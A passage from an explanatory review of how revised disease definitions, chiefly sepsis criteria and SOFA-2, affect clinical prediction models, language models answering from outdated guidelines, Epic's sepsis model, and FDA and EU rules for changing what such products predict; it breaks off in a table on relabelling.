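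Gradual changes in recording are much harder to find because they have no date. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from the MGH CLAI research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes patients whose first hospital stay is coded as Alzheimer's disease and whose later stays are increasingly coded as "unspecified dementia". Counting Alzheimer's codes would make the disease appear to be receding. The group scores each patient's record by checks such as whether the drugs and the type of clinic fit the diagnosis, but it has tested how these scores affect predictions only in synthetic records.

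All these comparisons work best soon after a change, before doctors respond to it. A Black patient whose eGFR drops from 21 to 19 because of a new formula may join the transplant list and receive a kidney before ever needing dialysis. The prescriptions, clinic visits and creatinine results in that patient's record then also change, because the patient's care and kidney function have changed.

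## Language models that learned the old criteria from text

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to predict the next word, using an enormous collection of text rather than a set of labeled patients. The text includes textbooks, guidelines, journal articles and web pages from many years, so it contains both old and new criteria for the same disease, often without dates. Doctors and patients who ask the models questions seldom say which version of the criteria they mean.

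The result resembles a model trained on mixed labels, except that the wording of the question can change which definition the answer follows. If v stands for a version of the definition, a rough description is

P(answer | question) = Σ_v P(v | question) × P(answer | question, v)

A man whose blood pressure averages 134/78 has hypertension under the American threshold of 130/80 but not under a threshold of 140/90. Suppose that when a question about him doesn't indicate which threshold to use, a model applies the lower one, and so answers yes, in 40% of conversations. Naming the 2025 American guideline in the question should raise that to nearly 100%.

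*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) includes test questions in different styles, all based on one section of that guideline. The direct question names the 2025 edition. Another describes a 62-year-old man with a blood pressure of 145/90 and asks only for his classification under "the current recommendations". Under the 2003 American guideline this was stage 1 hypertension, but it has been stage 2 since 2017. A model trained before the newest edition came out can't tell from this question that that edition exists.

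### Questions whose answers changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, took their questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and are often updated as new trials appear. Updates had changed the verdict on 512 questions. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update found that they may help. The team asked eight language models, without giving them any documents, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

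The eight models gave the superseded verdict for 32% to 41% of the questions. That is weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because random guessing among the three verdicts would give the superseded one a third of the time. Six of the models did match the old verdicts better than the new ones, but mostly by small margins. All eight came out between August 2023 and January 2025, so they are now old.

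The team could count how often OLMo 2's training text mentions each review because that text is public. Reviews published more recently had fewer mentions, and the decline was almost steady from year to year. Models also scored lower on reviews published after 2016 than on earlier ones. Both patterns suggest that newly revised criteria start at a disadvantage because fewer people have written about them.

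Cochrane reviews usually assess treatments, so these questions are only a rough guide to changes in disease definitions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it compares successive editions of official guidelines. It uses 721 multiple-choice questions, each of which names a guideline and the year of its latest edition. The options are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other plausible answers and "I don't know".

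| Model | Current answer | Superseded answer | Either of the other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

Even though the question gave the year of the new edition, GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined, which guessing can't explain.

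The team then changed the year in each question to that of the older edition, which made the superseded recommendation the right answer. Accuracy fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier level, so naming the edition helps much less than the formula above suggests. This matters to anyone who wants a language model to label old records by the criteria of their time, or to explain why a doctor in 2012 made a particular diagnosis.

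Models did better on current editions, even if older text is more plentiful, perhaps because some of these editions date from as early as 2008 and authors have had many years to cite them. Accuracy was lower for more recently updated guidelines, and it declined gradually instead of dropping at the end date of a model's training data. The risk of a superseded answer is therefore probably highest in the first years after a revision.

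### Newer models on newer guidelines

In January 2026, Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues tested free versions of three chatbots on the 2024 European blood pressure guideline (*Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, 2026). They asked each chatbot 40 questions, and before every question they told it to answer strictly from that guideline. The chatbots could also search the web. A physician judged 33 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers correct, and 32 each for ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

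All three chatbots did well on definitions and treatment targets. Several of their mistakes came from leaving out a condition in the guideline. For patients with elevated blood pressure and high cardiovascular risk, they often recommended drugs immediately, skipping the guideline's three months of lifestyle changes. The grading may be a little harsh, since ChatGPT's answer to one of these questions did say that lifestyle changes come first.

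A model that scores about 80% on a new guideline may still not follow what is new in it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed guidelines published after its release. In some cases the new edition had kept an old recommendation, and in others the advice required no special knowledge of the guideline. The European blood pressure questions did not separate new recommendations from old ones, so they can't show how often the chatbots gave an outdated answer.

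*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) did separate them. The team, mostly at Google Research, compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors. Of 283 revised American topics, 140 had changed in substance. The team used a language model to turn those changes, which included changes to diagnostic thresholds and first-choice drugs, into 630 patient descriptions. The descriptions did not mention a guideline, so this test resembles ordinary use more closely than the others do.

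Seven Gemini models, from 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.8 Flash, proposed what to do for each patient. Without documents to consult, they followed the new guidance in 70.9% of cases on average. Newer and larger models did better, but the team reports that models often gave the old recommendation.

### Retrieval, and what happens when it finds the wrong text

The most obvious remedy is to look up the current guideline and put it in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Vladika and colleagues tried a very simple version, adding the first abstract PubMed listed. Scores improved by 3 to 16 points out of 100 for all five models they tested this way, but the best score was only 42.

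Bergamaschi and colleagues tested retrieval more thoroughly. They also wrote 731 scenarios on which American and international guidance disagree, and told the model which region the patient was in. The table gives averages over the seven models. Some of these averages were calculated from the reported differences.

| Text in the prompt | New American guidance followed | International guidance followed |
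|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | about 58% |
| Results of a web search | about 75% | about 62% |
| The right guideline | about 86% | 77.0% |
| The superseded or foreign guideline | Lower than with no text, for every model | Lower than with no text, for every model |

Web search closed less than a third of the gap between no text and the right guideline. A search can miss a recent revision or return older and American pages alongside it. The last row shows that if a hospital gives its assistant a folder of guidelines and nobody replaces the old ones, the assistant may do worse than it would with no folder.

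The models scored 11 points lower on international cases from the start. They sometimes used British wording, such as telling the patient to call 999, but applied criteria more typical of the United States. A case in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) looks similar. The system flagged a British patient for not taking a statin at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.8%, although the threshold was 10%. The 2018 American cholesterol guideline used 7.5%, which may explain the error.

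These percentages warrant some caution because Gemini models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. The grader agreed with physicians on 89% of a separate set of 200 answers, but the team had not checked it against physicians on answers about the new or international guidance.

Retrieval can also fail after it has found the right document. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 one set of search tools, its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but a different set lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the first search found the correct guideline, but a second added web pages that conflicted with it. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) proposes translating guidelines into formal logic so that software can detect such conflicts.

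In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed the search step by giving 14 models both the old recommendation and the relevant passage from the new guideline. The test covered 1,709 revisions, including 116 changed thresholds and 177 changes to diagnosis. A grading model checked whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included every part of the revision.

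| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

An answer can reflect a guideline change and still be incomplete. Suppose a new guideline lowers the threshold for drug treatment from 140 to 130, but only for patients at high cardiovascular risk. The answer "treat from 130" gives the new number but omits the condition, much as the chatbots did with the European guideline. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, 61 of them clinically wrong.

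Leftovers from the old recommendation were less common, appearing in 5.9% of Qwen3 4B's answers. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% and made slightly more answers correct, but did not significantly increase the share that included the whole revision. Developers should still add the instruction, since doing so takes almost no effort.

Another approach is to make the retrieval software track editions. Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026), in *SentryLine*, built such a system for the breast and prostate cancer guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which the society updates on a rolling schedule. The software marks guidelines labelled as updates, checks whether an answer relies on the latest one, and adds a note when the retrieved passages document a change. Some test questions put an outdated standard beside the current one, and the table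 gives the share of these questions that each system answered fully correctly.

| Underlying model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval (three methods) | SentryLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 43.5% to 50.9% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3% | 51.9% to 62.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% | 30.6% to 42.6% | 44.4% |

Gemini was the strongest of the three models without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval made its answers worse, and SentryLine did only slightly better than no retrieval. With DeepSeek-R1, all three ordinary methods beat SentryLine. SentryLine's clearest advantages were on other kinds of question, such as those written for patients, so its benefit for superseded guidance is still uncertain. It adds a note only when the passages explicitly describe the change, so a threshold that a panel changed without comment could go unmarked.

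### Sepsis rules in the prompt and in the weights

A model can be given the right edition of the criteria and still apply it badly, especially if the criteria involve many measurements. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) tested this with SOFA and Sepsis-3 in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*. They posted the paper in December 2025 and later revised it to include newer models.

Each model received 24 hours of measurements from an intensive care patient. It had to find the worst value of each measurement, convert these values into organ scores and add them up. It then had to forecast the next 24 hours of measurements, score those, and decide whether the patient would meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The prompted models had the full rules and one worked example in the prompt. The team also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model),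 on 15,000 worked derivations that a program had generated from patient records.

The first column of results shows how often the model's lung score followed from the oxygen value it had written down. The next two show how often its total SOFA score matched the one calculated from the real measurements. F1 combines sensitivity and precision in one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Parameters | Lung score follows the rule | Total SOFA correct, first day | Total SOFA correct, forecast day | F1 for sepsis |
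|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompted | 8 billion | 56% | 11% | 12% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.6, prompted | 27 billion | 45% | 44% | 22% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 70 billion | 30% | 24% | 18% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 8 billion | over 99% | 98% | 20% | 0.25 |

The prompted models did badly on the total partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each of the six organ scores right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 38% of the time. A model with extra training on medical text, including text about these definitions, did no better, getting 8% of first-day totals right.

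Fine-tuning almost eliminated errors in applying the rules but did little to improve the forecast. Adding a separate forecasting model raised F1 to 0.31, about the same as XGBoost, which predicted the sepsis label without applying the rules. The next day's measurements are hard to predict with any of these methods.

The comparison favors the fine-tuned model, which trained on 15,000 examples while the others were given one. Privacy rules for the patient data also prevented the use of commercial models, so the results do not show how well the strongest current systems would perform with the same prompt.

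### Training again after each revision

The fine-tuned model learned the 1996 version of SOFA. Its training examples contain worked cases but never state the general rule, so the prompt has no threshold for an engineer to edit. After the hospital switches to SOFA-2, the model will still give the lungs two points for a patient with an oxygen ratio of 260, although SOFA-2 gives one.

To update the model, the team would have to rewrite the program that generates derivations, rerun it on the records and retrain the model. That is feasible for SOFA because no doctor has to write the examples. But the records must contain the data used in the new score, and somebody has to check that the old thresholds no longer appear in the model's answers.

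Fine-tuning is harder when the guideline is prose. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) updated a 4-billion-parameter model with current American cancer guidelines. They turned recommendations that the model rejected into exam questions, then tested the model on cancer staging and on a broader set of clinicians' requests.

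| Version of the model | Cancer stage correct | Score on clinicians' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuned, best question format | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrieval, two methods | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Direct editing of stored facts, two methods | 63.8% and 57.9% | 0.099 and 0.087 |

Retrieval improved staging only slightly and made the model worse at other tasks, perhaps because added text easily distracts such a small model. Bergamaschi and colleagues similarly found that short excerpts worked better than full guidelines, especially for smaller models. Fine-tuning worked best here, but the fine-tuned model still got more than a third of the stages wrong.

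The study also shows that a successful update can lower a model's score on an outdated test, which could lead a hospital using only that test to reject the better model. On an older lung cancer benchmark whose answers were largely out of date, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. On lung cancer cases graded by current standards, it rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

### Calling a program that holds the rule

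A rule engine is an ordinary program that applies written criteria exactly. A language model can pass it a patient's measurements and report the result. After a revision, a programmer can change the rule in one place without retraining the language model.

Updating an automated system to use new disease names can be quick. In June 2023 specialists renamed non-alcoholic fatty liver disease "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease". According to *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)*, the developers of an automated system for interpreting liver tests mapped the new names directly onto its existing results in 2024 and sent users a newsletter explaining the change.

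The renaming also changed the criteria. *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* explains that the diagnosis now requires at least one cardiometabolic risk factor, such as diabetes, as well as fat in the liver. An old result can be safely mapped to the new name only if it already required such a factor. The same review notes that current European guidelines use the old and new names as synonyms, so a language model trained on this literature could easily treat the revision as only a change of name. No study appears to have tested language models on the revision.

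A rule engine also depends on the numbers it receives. In Staniek and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.6 reported the first day's creatinine correctly for 96% of patients but the urine output for only 28%. A perfect SOFA calculator would have returned many wrong scores from those inputs. If the hospital stores the measurements in a database, the calculator should take them directly from there instead of from the language model.

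Staniek and colleagues argue that a fixed program can't use doctors' corrections to learn a hospital's own exceptions, such as different kidney scoring for patients with a chronic condition. Their fine-tuned model learned exceptions from examples, but the team had no real corrections from doctors and wrote the exceptions as rules themselves. A programmer could have added the same rules to a calculator. The case for fine-tuning may be stronger where doctors can recognize an exception but can't state it precisely.

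The patient with an oxygen ratio of 260 shows how the remedies differ on the day a hospital adopts SOFA-2.

| Remedy | Lung score for a ratio of 260 |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 if the search returns the 2025 table and the model applies it; probably 2 if it returns the 1996 table |
| Fine-tuning on SOFA-1 | 2 until someone retrains the model |
| Rule engine | 1 once a programmer updates the threshold, if the engine receives the right ratio |

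For numerical criteria such as these, a rule engine is the safest choice. It can't replace a clinician's judgment about whether a child's conversation or eye contact meets the criteria for autism, so for those criteria a language model needs the current text and a clinician needs to check its answer. A rule engine must also use the right edition. A hospital that keeps both SOFA calculators has to specify which one the language model should call, because the old one will still return a score without warning.

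## Sepsis products in use and the rules for changing what they predict

A hospital that buys a sepsis model also gets the vendor's definition of sepsis. Epic Systems changed its model's definition in 2022 without authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The maker of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorized in 2024, is not allowed even to recalibrate the model for a particular hospital.

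### What Epic's first version predicted

Epic supplies health records software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model was a regression that used the same coefficients at every hospital and rescored each patient every 15 minutes.

Epic labeled a hospital stay in its training data as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed were labeled as not having it. Karandeep Singh, who led the university's evaluation, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

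*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The study counted a stay as sepsis if it met the federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two SIRS signs and one failing organ within six hours. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The table shows the results for alerts at a score of 6 or more.

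| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases by flagging 18% of all stays, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the flagged patients who had sepsis. The model found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

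Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company said that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup with a low alert threshold, and that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The 183 patients are a fair point in the model's favor. The threshold is a weaker defense, because AUROC does not depend on it, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed even more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed.

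### How much the definition explains

Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. If that difference explained everything, the model should do well on labels like Epic's and badly on others. The published results only partly fit that pattern. The table includes an evaluation by Cull and colleagues that Dutta and colleagues cite, and results on Sepsis-3 labels from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

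| Test of version 1 | Label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | Billing, with onset at treatment | 0.76–0.83 |
| Cull and colleagues | Diagnosis codes | 0.83 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Surveillance criteria, or codes with SIRS and organ failure | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |

The model did reach its advertised score on labels made from diagnosis codes. But in the last row, its AUROC varied by as much as 0.19 between hospitals that all used Sepsis-3, which is about the size of the gap between Cull's result and Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A large teaching hospital such as Michigan's would probably have got a poor result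 under any of these definitions.

The definition used in training probably did more harm than the one used in testing. Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment of treatment and also included antibiotics among the model's inputs. A model built this way can score well by detecting that doctors have begun treatment. In a later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, which Dutta and colleagues summarize, the AUROC was 0.62 before patients met the sepsis criteria and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, before treatment began. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release reported by Becker's Hospital Review that the team suspected some of the model's data encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

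Timing was also a problem in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model at two county hospitals using Sepsis-3 labels. The alert appeared at some point for 41% of the patients with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 15%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic answered Kamran's study by citing research on patients' outcomes. In the best-known of these studies, Cull's team found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But the team used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. If the alerts made doctors more attentive to mild sepsis, and coders recorded more of it, the death rate among coded patients would fall even if the alerts saved no one. Dutta and colleagues also raise this concern.

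### A new target and local training

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, which was then Sepsis-3 with the original SOFA score.

Epic changed the model as well as the definition. The new model combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own records before using it. Dutta's team in Massachusetts, for example, used about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. Epic still chose the inputs, the type of model and the Sepsis-3 target.

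Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the same patients and Sepsis-3 labels. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site. The target, the algorithm and the local training all changed together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new definition.

The new version also depends much less on doctors' actions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss before doctors recognized sepsis, but their AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 before the first lactate order, compared with 0.89 overall.

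The table shows the new version's results with each health system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of the cases in the study.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Precision | Sepsis cases excluded from the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

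A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold, since a threshold of 14 in Michigan catches the same share of cases as 37 in Atlanta. The last column matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before having a blood count, following Epic's advice to ignore scores from that hour for such patients. In Michigan, an alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

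The alerts may have affected the labels. A Sepsis-3 label requires a culture and antibiotics, and a doctor may order both because of an alert, so that the alert then counts as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version went live. Doctors in Massachusetts never saw the scores, so this problem can't have affected the AUROC of 0.89 there.

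In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organizations, with a total of 731 hospitals, used the new version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one. "The Epic sepsis model" therefore predicts a billing label from before 2018 at some hospitals and Sepsis-3 at others.

### What FDA authorized in the Sepsis ImmunoScore

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, works more like a laboratory test than an alarm. A doctor who suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture can also order the score. The software combines up to 22 items, including age, vital signs and blood tests, and places the patient in one of four risk categories.

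FDA authorized the score on April 2, 2024, as the first AI tool of its kind for sepsis. In its order, FDA (2024) says the score helps doctors assess the risk of "presence of or progression to sepsis within 24 hours", but does not say which definition of sepsis it is using.

According to the copy of FDA's review summary in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the score gives the risk that a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria within 24 hours. For the main validation study, three physicians read each patient's whole chart and judged whether an infection had raised the SOFA score by at least two points. If they could not tell whether the infection was the cause, they still had to choose an answer, and the majority decided.

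*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, reports that the model's training labels came from a program that applied Sepsis-3 to the records of 2,366 patients. Physicians labeled the 698 test patients, who were at other hospitals. The developers therefore trained the model on one version of the definition and tested it on another, although both were called Sepsis-3. The AUROC was 0.85 in the training group and 0.81 in the test group. The lower score may come from the new hospitals, the different labels, or the model having been fitted to the training group.

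| Risk category | Patients | With sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 1.9% |
| High | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 8.7% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 18.2% |

Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the result arrived and 52 developed it later. The AUROC was 0.84 for the first group and 0.76 for the second. The intended use covers both groups, which is reasonable because the treatment is similar, but the headline figure mostly measures detection of existing sepsis.

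FDA also worried that the physicians worked at the hospitals where the patients had been treated. Prenosis had other physicians reread 70 of the charts, and they agreed with the original decision in 68. That is much higher agreement than among clinicians who read autism files, but all the physicians followed the same instructions and used the same SOFA score, so the check can't show how many labels would change under SOFA-2.

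### What SOFA-2 would mean for the claims

Nobody has relabelled the 698 patients with SOFA-2. In the earlier comparisons, the label changed for 3.9% of infected emergency patients in China and 10.4% of infected intensive care patients in Zhu's study. At those rates, between 27 and 73 of the 698 patients would change label.

The effect would depend on which patients' diagnoses changed. If SOFA-2 added ten sepsis cases in the low-risk category and changed nothing else, the rate of sepsis in that category would rise from 3.0% to 7.3%, and the share of all cases above the low category would fall from 95% to 89%. The ImmunoScore would still meet FDA's main test, because the low and high categories would remain far apart. But doctors use the low category to help rule out sepsis, and a patient in it would be more than twice as likely as before to have the disease.

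Such additions are plausible because the software's 22 inputs do not include urine output or body weight, which SOFA-2 uses together to score kidney function. Without urine output as an input, the model can't respond directly to low values, even if it is trained on accurate labels.

Prenosis can keep using the original SOFA score, because its published results still hold for that score and FDA's order does not require a particular edition. The order requires a clinically justified reference standard, a description of that standard in the labeling, and a plan for monitoring performance after sale, including ways to identify why performance has changed. A hospital that has switched to SOFA-2 could easily mistake the effect of its new sepsis labels for a failing model, so the product's labeling should state which SOFA score Prenosis used.

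### When a new target needs a new FDA submission

FDA put the ImmunoScore in its middle risk class and required other companies with similar products to file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), before selling them. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81, a company must file a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a "major change or modification in the intended use".

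The regulation does not mention disease definitions, so the following answers are inferences from its wording.

| Change to the ImmunoScore | Probable result |
|---|---|
| State in the labeling that the results refer to the original SOFA | No new submission, but a record of the company's reasoning |
| Keep the model and add a claim about sepsis under SOFA-2 | Probably a new submission, because doctors would rely on new performance figures |
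| Retrain the model on SOFA-2 labels | New submission, unless FDA has already authorized a plan for the change |
| Offer the score for patients without a blood culture | New submission, because the intended use changes |

In December 2022 Congress gave companies a way to get some changes approved in advance. A company describes future modifications in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews along with the device. If the company later makes a change exactly as the plan describes, it does not need another submission. In its final guidance, from December 2024, FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol has to cover how the company will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The device must also stay within its intended use.

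A switch to SOFA-2 could fit in such a plan because the score already exists. The company could specify the new labelling code, the number of charts physicians will reread, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity in each group of patients whose labels change. A plan limited to retraining on newer data would not cover the switch, because the reference standard would change too. A plan for a future Sepsis-4 would be much harder to write. Nobody knows its criteria, so the company can't say what it will test or whether the product will still have the same intended use.

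The broad word "sepsis" in the ImmunoScore's intended use makes it easier to argue that a new edition of the definition leaves the use unchanged, but doctors learn less from it about what the score predicts. The best compromise is to keep the broad wording in the intended use and give the exact version of the definition beside the performance figures.

These plans are still not standard for sepsis products. Bhargava and colleagues say the ImmunoScore's authorization does not allow local calibration or any adjustment of the model. FDA's database lists no authorized plan for IntelliSep, a blood test for sepsis risk that the agency cleared in November 2025.

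### Why Epic could change its definition freely

American law exempts some decision support software from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a risk score or the probability of a condition as a regulated device. Hospitals kept using sepsis tools that FDA had not reviewed. Bhargava and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no other AI tool for sepsis had FDA authorization, so Epic had changed what its tool predicts two years earlier without that authorization. FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

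The product that FDA reviewed has a documented reference standard, but its manufacturer can't easily change that standard when the definition of sepsis is revised. Epic could adopt Sepsis-3 and let every hospital retrain the model, but outside researchers had to explain to the public what the first version had predicted.

A separate federal rule is meant to provide that missing information. Since January 2025, certified health records systems that supply predictive models have had to show users facts about each model, including its intended use, its output, its training data and how the developer tested it. A developer could probably still describe the output as "risk of sepsis" without naming an edition of the sepsis definition. In December 2025 the US health department proposed repealing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. If the repeal takes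 effect, hospitals will need to ask for the same facts in their contracts.

### European rules

In the European Union, an independent organization called a notified body checks most medical software of this kind before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a company with a certificate for its technical documentation needs the notified body's approval for changes that "could affect the safety and performance of the device". Retraining on SOFA-2 labels would almost certainly need this approval. Older products still sold under the previous law lose their transitional status if the company makes a significant change to their design or intended purpose, so adopting a new disease definition could require a full assessment under the current regulation.

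The AI Act separately requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification," which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. As in the United States, the provider can describe some changes in advance. If the system continues to learn, those changes do not count as substantial modifications under the Act.

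The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A company planning to relabel its data for SOFA-2 therefore needs to check which date applies to its product, but the device regulation applies either way.

### One hospital, several definitions

Even if a vendor updates its model promptly, the organizations that pay a hospital and assess its care may keep using another definition. The federal quality measure SEP-1 is still mandatory and still uses the SIRS signs with organ dysfunction. Dutta and colleagues report that a proposed national measure of hospital deaths is now based on the Adult Sepsis Event, the surveillance definition, and that revisions to this definition are also being considered. Some private insurers review claims using Sepsis-3.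 UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest, began doing so in 2019.

These rules can conflict for the same patient. Suppose a woman has pneumonia, a temperature of 38.9°C, a pulse of 110 and a blood lactate of 2.6, but a SOFA score of zero. SEP-1 counts a lactate above 2 as organ dysfunction, so the hospital must show that it treated her for severe sepsis on time. SOFA does not include lactate, so an insurer that applies Sepsis-3 can refuse to pay for sepsis.

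The definitions also date the onset of sepsis differently and include different kinds of patient. These figures come from Dutta and colleagues' study in Massachusetts.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Cases sent home from the emergency department | 374 | 44 | 6 |
| Median warning from Epic's new model | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
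| Precision of its alerts | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

A hospital might buy an alert to improve its SEP-1 results, but more than nine in ten of these alerts would be for patients who do not count as SEP-1 cases. Singh similarly warned in 2021 that Epic's first version would not really help a health system improve its quality measures.

The hospital doesn't control the federal measure or the insurer's policy, so it can't use the best definition for every purpose. It has to store a separate label for each one, with the definition's edition and the onset time, and evaluate the same alert against each label. A hospital that also runs both SOFA scores would have at least four sepsis labels for every patient: Sepsis-3 under each score, SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event.

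## How developers can relabel, retrain and flag a model

After a revision, a developer should first check whether a program can compute the new label from the stored records. If so, relabelling the whole training set mostly takes programming time. Otherwise, somebody has to read charts or reassess patients, and the developer may be able to afford that only for a sample. The table shows whether a program can compute the new label for each revision described so far.

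| Revision | What changed | Can a program relabel old records? | Main cost | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 to Sepsis-3 (2016) | Disease concept and measurements | Mostly, if they hold the blood tests and consciousness scores | Labelling code, plus choices about infection and onset time | Relabel everything and retrain |
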